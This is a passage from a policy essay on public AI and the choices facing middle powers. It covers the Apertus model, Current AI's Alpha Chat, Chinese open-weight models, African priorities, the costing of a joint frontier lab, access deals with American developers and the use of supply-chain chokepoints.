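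The second product is Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI and outside contributors built in seven weeks. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that, unlike commercial rivals, Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations, shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them delete all their data with one click. Commercial developers could offer the same features, but those that earn money from engagement have little reason to. Alpha Chat has reached version 0.2, under the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules.", according to *Make AI Yours*, an update from AI Potluck, the project behind it.

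### Google as a funder

Current AI is a public alternative to the large technology companies, so taking money from Google and Salesforce is an obvious problem. Stanciuc reports that Bdeir's answer is, "They're not investors, they're funders". The two companies own no part of Current AI and expect no return.

That answers the worry that Google could sell Current AI or demand profits from it. It is less reassuring about influence, because a funder without control can still decline to give again, and a foundation with $2.1 billion left to raise has reason to avoid projects that would annoy its donors. It would help to know how much each company promised, since Current AI could afford to lose Google's support if it amounted to $10 million.

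One piece of evidence in Current AI's favour is that it built Alpha Chat on a Swiss public model, chosen after an independent evaluation, when it could have used one of Google's open-weight Gemma models. But Alpha Chat is a prototype and is not a threat to any company. The harder test would come if it began to take users from Google's Gemini.

Corporate money is one governance problem for Current AI, and weak public accountability is another. People can vote out a government that runs a public service badly. A farmer in Kenya has no such power over Current AI, even though Kenya is a partner, and French voters have it only indirectly.

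### Apertus, a public model

Researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), lists contributors from nine research institutions and a law firm.

The developers set out to comply with Swiss copyright and data protection law and with the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. They excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* cites a study by the project's leaders which found that respecting these opt-outs led to almost no loss of performance on everyday tasks and general knowledge. If that holds up, it is useful to any government that wants a lawful model, though it is still unclear how much specialised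 knowledge is lost.

Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its training data contains more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in over 1,500 languages, and about 60% of the text is English. EPFL first announced that the model had "fluency" in over 1,000 languages and later changed the word to "capability". The correction matters because a model trained on a little text in a language may still be unable to advise a patient in it.

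The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model, has over 20 million chip-hours a year there for more than 800 researchers. At two dollars an hour, a typical rental price for an older chip, that computing time would cost about $40 million a year. By that rough estimate, Current AI's commitments could fund ten years of computing for a programme like Switzerland's.

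The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* describes Apertus as competitive with the top open models of the same size, but the best open models are now far larger. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, finds that it has passed four million downloads and has real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Downloads overstate use, since one organisation may download a model many times and a student may try it only once.

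A better sign is that the canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, uses an adapted version for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Translation suits a small multilingual model, and an administration may prefer not to send its drafts to a foreign company.

Public developers also lack the stream of user feedback that helps companies improve their models. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss privacy company Proton will help address this by sharing feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer.

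### Free models from China

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit, under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and sell it. R1 reasons through a problem at length before it answers, and came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

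Version 1.5 of Apertus added reasoning and the ability to work with images and audio. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* dates the release to July 2026, eighteen months after R1. Chinese developers have improved on R1 in the meantime, and their best open-weight models now outscore even Mistral Large 4. A hospital that wants the most capable model it can run on its own machines should probably start with a Chinese one.

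Outsiders can inspect any part of the training process of Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded model, according to AIhub. DeepSeek's open-weight models don't allow this. A publisher can check whether Apertus's developers used its articles, a researcher who finds that the model gives biased medical advice can look for the cause in the data, and a university can use the model to teach students how to build one. Commercial developers have good reasons to keep their data secret, including competition and copyright suits, so public money may be the only dependable way to get this openness.

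The benefits have limits. Few people can check 15 trillion tokens for anything they don't already know to look for, and only an institution with thousands of chips can repeat the training. Many users also don't need to know where a model's faults came from if they can correct them. DeepSeek's R1 repeated Chinese government positions on subjects such as Taiwan, and within a month the American company Perplexity had used R1 without its original training data to publish a version retrained to answer freely.

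Chatham House judges foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones. But it warns that relying on DeepSeek or Meta's Llama may still leave them dependent on the developer, which decides whether to publish a successor.

Free model weights weaken the case for spending public money on another general-purpose model whose main attraction is that people can download it, but they strengthen the case for funding nearly everything used with a model. Recorded medical conversations in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, are more useful when a strong free model can learn from them, and so are independent tests and public computers to run the result. The case for Apertus is mixed. Better free products exist, but Apertus has few competitors as a scientific instrument, and $40 million a year is a reasonable price for an instrument that 800 researchers share.

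### Who gets the money?

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has a more basic objection. In *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, its directors Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West warn that public spending on AI may entrench the companies that already dominate it. Large models need chips and cloud services that few firms sell, so a government that subsidises AI in the name of independence passes much of the money to those firms. A government that has staked its prestige on AI also becomes less willing to regulate it. AI Now wants governments to decide first which public problem they want to solve, and to accept that a large model may not be the answer.

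The same criticism applies to open models. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does little to spread power in AI, because anyone who wants to build or run a large model still needs the same concentrated resources. They add that companies profit from openness when outsiders improve their tools for free. The Brazilian scholars Rafael Grohmann and Alexandre Costa Barbosa call it "sovereignty as a service" when large technology companies sell customers independence from those same companies.

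Public AI's record supports part of this. The Swiss project says its supercomputer came from more than 15 years of collaboration with Nvidia and the American manufacturer HPE. Apertus is available through a non-profit service whose partners include Amazon Web Services, according to Public AI's *Try Apertus*. Chatham House finds that most countries depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing.

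Advocates of public AI mostly concede the point about hardware. In a 2025 white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and colleagues treat publicness as a matter of degree. On that view, a public model trained on Nvidia chips is better than a subscription to a private one, even if it falls short of the ideal. The Public AI Network, an international group of researchers and campaigners, stresses that a public good should stay public, which a company's free model may not. Switzerland paid Nvidia once for its chips, and nobody can withdraw the model it trained on them.

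The reply works better for models and data than for subsidised computing time. If a start-up fails after India has paid part of its bill for Nvidia chips, the public may have nothing left, whereas speech recordings that India pays for and publishes will still be available to everyone in ten years.

Because the recordings are open to everyone, Google can also train Gemini on them. Whether this is a success depends on what public AI is for. If the aim is to give a Marathi-speaking farmer AI that works in her language, it hardly matters who built it. But Tisné also told Kahn that AI could concentrate power in a few firms, and public datasets that improve those firms' products do nothing to prevent that. Advocates often promise both to help people like the farmer and to limit the power of large firms, but projects that help her may also strengthen those firms.

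### African priorities

At the launch, Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the US and China have more in common than they realise. African governments have reason to doubt this, because France can borrow money for data centres and has Mistral, while many African researchers can't get enough computing time to adapt even a free model.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its member states endorsed in July 2024, starts from this position. It treats AI as a means of development in fields such as farming, health and education, and calls for the prerequisites: computing infrastructure, electricity, connectivity, skills, and data that reflect African languages and conditions. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced plans for a $60 billion fund of public, private and philanthropic money. That is 24 times Current AI's five-year goal, but the money is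 even further from being paid out than Current AI's commitments.

Tisné may be right that data is the bottleneck for a French cancer researcher, but for a university in Malawi the bottleneck is at least as likely to be compute. A fully open model with 70 billion parameters is of little use there without machines to run it. Small models help, and the Swiss team released 16 of them in June 2026. Sunno Sutra avoids the problem by running on the device.

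African and other Global South advocates also want control over their data, which is hard to reconcile with full openness. Companies have taken communities' text from the web without asking. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share language data on their own terms, told Pollard that taking data from the internet was the "original sin" of many AI tools. A community that sets its own terms may well want to charge Google but give a local clinic free access. Public AI can accommodate this, but the dataset would then not be open to everyone in the way that Apertus is.

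Belli, who works in Rio de Janeiro, wants countries to cooperate on institutions and technology so that they can shape AI without controlling all of it. Many of these governments could accept that compromise. African states would benefit most from starting with shared computing. The service that hosts Apertus already uses public supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Australia, but it lists no African partners.

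## Build a frontier model, follow behind, or buy access

A middle power that wants frontier AI can help to build it, settle for a model that follows close behind, or buy access from the companies that have it. Leicht favours buying. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June shutdown of Fable 5, he estimates that building a frontier model through a joint laboratory would cost the member states about $500 billion over four years. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Britain, Japan and South Korea could contribute talent and chip industries, but he doubts they could be relied on to join because they need American security guarantees.

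| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $275–300bn | About 3 million recent Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | $80bn | Cheaper energy for voters and industry, payments to host regions and to people the project harms |
| Staff | $65bn | Seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others |
| Company buyouts | $25bn | Teams and technology from developers such as Mistral and Cohere |
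| Rented compute | $25bn | Computing until the new data centres open |
| Energy | $13bn | Electricity, power plants and grid upgrades |
| Foreign AI agents | $3bn | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. All of them are guesses, and Leicht warns that his compute figures in particular "might be off by a lot", though he trusts the order of magnitude. He took the number of chips from what one large American lab has already scheduled. He allows $10 billion for staff, although 150 researchers at his suggested $5–8 million a year would cost $3–5 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the total. The $80 billion for political compensation matters more, and he supports it only by comparing it with what governments spent during Covid and the energy crisis.

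The joint lab would cost about $125 billion a year. Mistral's record €3 billion round in September would fund it for ten days. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent one cluster from xAI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. Leicht thinks comparisons with these companies are misleading because much of their compute serves billions of customers, whom the joint lab would not have at first.

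For the EU, Canada and Australia together, $125 billion is roughly half a percent of annual output, so middle powers could probably afford to build a frontier model if they acted together. Leicht gives a better reason for doubt than cost, which is that cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a technology they still consider speculative, and keep paying while voters turn against it and Washington tries to buy off individual members. Four years of funding might not be enough either. He thinks the lab could release a frontier model within about two years if all went well, but that this would help "for about three months" unless the members kept subsidising the lab or it found customers.

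### Cheaper joint projects

Most proposals for a joint lab are much more modest. Their economic logic is sound. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save most by sharing the training. Each can then run the model on its own machines, for its own hospitals or army, without asking the others.

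Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They think pooled capacity in Europe and elsewhere could probably produce a frontier model in the next few years, but concede that keeping up would take significantly more investment. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. That number overstates the talent middle powers have now, since it includes people who left for California.

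The best-known plan is named after CERN. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, about a tenth of Leicht's annual budget. The institution would mainly work to make AI trustworthy, pursuing several lines of research at once. euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal* called for about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, and was open to Canada and Japan.

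These sums would pay for a great deal of research, but they would pay for a frontier model only if researchers found a much cheaper way to build one. Leicht considers that unlikely, because a lab with more compute and talent would probably find it first. Being behind the frontier matters less if the aim is to learn how to make AI reliable.

On 2 December 2026, seven European governments launched a still smaller project, the non-profit European Future AI Lab, which the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls historic. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that governments will add time on public computers and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. That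 five-year total is less than Anthropic pays xAI in rent for one month.

### Is a fast follower ever the answer?

Europe already has a fast follower in Mistral, and keeping one going costs far less than $500 billion. Leicht thinks this solves the wrong problem, because a country doesn't need a fast follower whether or not the US government restricts access to the best models. If the US reserves them for its own agencies and a few chosen buyers, and they determine who wins in business and war, a country whose AI is some months behind loses anyway. If the US doesn't restrict them, the country can import them for less than it would cost to build worse ones, and spend the difference on putting them to use.

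He adds that a closed frontier makes following harder. Followers learn by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and by watching what the leading models can do. They can't do either if the leader keeps its model private. The leader's private coding agents would also help it pull further ahead.

The dilemma assumes that access is all or nothing and that a government knows which situation it is in before it decides what to fund. Several likely cases fall between full access and none.

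One is a short cut-off. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to another American model. A European model would have mattered much more if Washington had restricted all the big American developers at once. That was plausible. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, but later relented.

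Allies could share the cost of a fallback, as Leicht suggested for Mistral in his earlier essay on imports. But all the members would turn to it at the same time, so somebody would have to pay for enough chips to serve them all, and those chips would sit idle or do less urgent work until then. A Chinese open-weight model on government servers is a much cheaper reserve. A shared follower model is worth its price mainly for work that officials won't trust to a Chinese model, and as insurance in case Chinese developers stop releasing their weights.

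Sensitive data is a stronger reason to follow behind. A defence ministry may want to train a model on secret data it would not share with an American company, and Leicht grants that a domestic developer is useful for this. The ministry could start from any good open-weight model, but it would still need people who know how to retrain it, and a fast follower employs such people.

A follower model can also help a country import AI on better terms. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a world in which a dominant exporter restricts supply far more often than it cuts it off. A buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse a bad offer. Leicht accepts that Chinese open models already weaken American developers' leverage a little. Every buyer gets that benefit, including those who paid nothing towards it, so each government has a reason to let others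 pay.

How tolerable it is to follow behind depends on the frontier premium, the added value of having the newest model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), as translated into Chinese by Huxiu (2026), cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to six months. That delay is a nuisance for most office work, but it could be decisive when defending a network against an attacker with the newest model.

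Despite the dilemma he poses, Leicht would encourage fast followers through ordinary economic policy, as long as governments don't force ministries and companies to use inferior products. He opposes an expensive state project to build a follower as protection against losing access to frontier models. He is probably right about that, but the cases in between justify modest support for a follower, especially one that several countries share.

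### What an access deal has to secure

Unlike an ordinary subscription, an access deal secures a country's use of foreign models or compute on negotiated terms. Leicht wants governments to sign these deals with the major developers. The deals would cover the state's own use and set minimum terms for private companies' contracts.

The terms of an access deal should protect against the specific risk, whether that is a price rise, reduced supply or a cut-off. Data centre deals should not tie the country to one developer's models, so that it can still switch. A secure data centre at home is of little use for national security work unless a contract lets the model run there. Chatham House also recommends that the parties specify in writing when either may suspend the deal, and that the buyer keep engineers who can evaluate foreign systems and replace those systems if the terms worsen.

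A contract with a company does not bind the US government, however. Winter-Levy and his colleagues note that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order. A good contract might have secured compensation or reserved capacity on older models. Only an agreement with the US government could have promised more, and governments sometimes break their agreements too.

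### Who holds the off switch?

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. It offers to help governments build local data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, and partner countries contribute money. Leicht considers most of these deals too limited to supply a whole economy.

Britain has mostly signed statements of intent. Its memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025) cover the use of AI in public services and are not legally binding. Stargate UK, announced in September 2025, was to run OpenAI's models on Nvidia chips in data centres owned by the British company Nscale. The same month, Britain and the US signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, which Leicht thinks came closest to the broad framework he wants. The US suspended the deal in December 2025 over a wider trade dispute that had little to do with AI.

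The Gulf states had more to offer. The United Arab Emirates brought capital and energy to its Stargate project and also promised to finance data centres in America. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN buys chips for its own data centres, which also host foreign companies. Both countries needed Washington's permission, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each for HUMAIN and the Emirati group G42, on condition that they met security and reporting rules.

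| Arrangement | Chips | Models | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Nvidia chips under US licence, in a G42 data centre | OpenAI's | OpenAI and the US government |
| HUMAIN | HUMAIN's, under US licence | Its own, plus its customers' | HUMAIN for its own models; Washington for new chips |
| Stargate UK, as announced | Nvidia chips in Nscale's data centres | OpenAI's | OpenAI and the US government |
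| Britain's memoranda | The developers' or their cloud suppliers' | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | The developers and the US government |

HUMAIN has the most control because it can fall back on its own models. The Emirates could claim the same control over models developed in Abu Dhabi, but not over the OpenAI models at the Stargate site. Still, if OpenAI withdrew, the buildings and power supply would remain in Abu Dhabi, so the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the Emirates.

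Supporters of access deals hope to strengthen this sort of mutual need. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises democracies to help the US compete with China, for instance by hosting data centres, and to insist on lasting access to frontier AI in return, which it admits is hard. Leicht has since proposed closer ties in which American labs supply models and European manufacturers supply data and expertise.

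*"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) rejects the whole approach. Caffarra, a competition economist, expects that once a factory depends on an American model, the American company will control the combined system and keep the profits, as happened in cloud computing. She wants Europe to build its own stack instead. Her warning is reasonable, because a lab that has learned from a manufacturer's data may need the manufacturer less. But a European stack would take years to build and would depend on American chips for much of that time, so governments would still need to negotiate now.

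### Using chokepoints

A country's strongest guarantee of access may be supplying something the US can't easily buy elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Japan and Germany supply vital materials and optics.

Leicht's joint lab would use these goods as a "coercion shield". If the US stopped selling it chips, the members would restrict supplies of machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia would suffer at once, so it would lobby Washington to allow the chip sales. Leicht thinks the threat could work because the members would ask the US only to keep selling chips. He also calls it highly risky, since the members would be using most of their bargaining power on one project.

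The threat is easier to make than to carry out. Factories that already have ASML's machines would keep producing, and many of them are in Taiwan, which has done nothing to provoke the Netherlands. Withholding memory chips would hurt sooner, but Korean companies would lose their best customers and their American competitor, Micron, would benefit. ASML's machines also contain light sources made in San Diego, which the US could withhold in retaliation.

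Brookings expects Washington to answer even a cautious coalition with tighter chip licences, stricter cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security ties. It therefore advises against using supply chains to apply pressure, and hopes that visible mutual dependence will restrain both sides. That advice is prudent, but mutual dependence restrains each side because the other could use it as leverage, even if no minister mentions it.

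Some analysts also want middle powers to use their position to shape AI safety rules. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) urges Canada and the EU to demand visibility into powerful models that companies have not released. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht considers the harsher possibility that countries in a weak bargaining position will use regulation or export controls on ASML's machines to slow AI down.

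Chokepoints are better suited to modest demands, such as letting foreign inspectors test a model, than to demanding a slowdown. The US could allow testing without giving up its lead, but it would do all it could to resist a slowdown. Even so, threatening to stop ASML's sales to secure testing would be disproportionate and hard to believe. Access to the European market is a more credible lever, and Brookings notes that it has already changed how American technology companies behave. Waiting may weaken every kind of leverage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

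### Carnegie's four futures

Whether to build, follow or buy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

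In Chokepoint World, a few companies make rapid gains from enormous amounts of compute, and learn to prevent distillation and protect their secrets. The US has the means and a motive to restrict the best systems, and allies may get access only for their government agencies. A country has the most reason in this scenario to want a place in the supply chain that makes the US reluctant to cut it off. A fast follower does little good here, much as Leicht argues.

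If cheap models can do nearly everything that expensive ones do, money is better spent on using AI than on training it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* recommends this course for middle powers in general, because they have functioning companies and bureaucracies to transform. Fast AI progress leaves them less time for that transformation. A joint frontier lab looks most promising under Tiered Access, where the best models are worth having and improve slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up.

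The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Progress is fast, but a lag of four to six months suggests that a frontier model's advantage is small, while the 26-point gap on the Intelligence Index suggests that it is large. The Carnegie analysts advise governments to keep their options open and to invest in chokepoints, which they consider valuable in almost every scenario.

### Specialise, share or pool

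Chatham House's four strategies (specialise, align, share or hedge) allow more for differences between countries, but each has a drawback. A country that specialises has to guess which parts of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s, and then keep them. Britain let Google buy the AI lab DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. It recommends giving governments the power to block such sales, and making deals that exchange a country's speciality for long-term access to models.

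Aligning with a superpower is quick and saves money, but the superpower may later stop helping. Sharing works among countries that trust one another and can enforce common rules, though Chatham House doesn't expect it to make the EU a frontier leader. Hedging suits Japan and Singapore, which have the engineers to combine several suppliers' products, but it can make all those suppliers' governments suspicious.

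Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. The countries would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, especially in power grids, hospitals, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system and may refuse a cheaper Chinese one. They would start with Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested.

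The plan's aims are modest, but Brookings estimates it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, close to the cost of Leicht's moonshot. Governments could create part of the demand with existing budgets. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1% of that would be twice the €10 billion of public money now on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. Binding orders of this kind helped Airbus succeed. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with many members but little capital and no product of its own, never produced a rival to the American companies. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.
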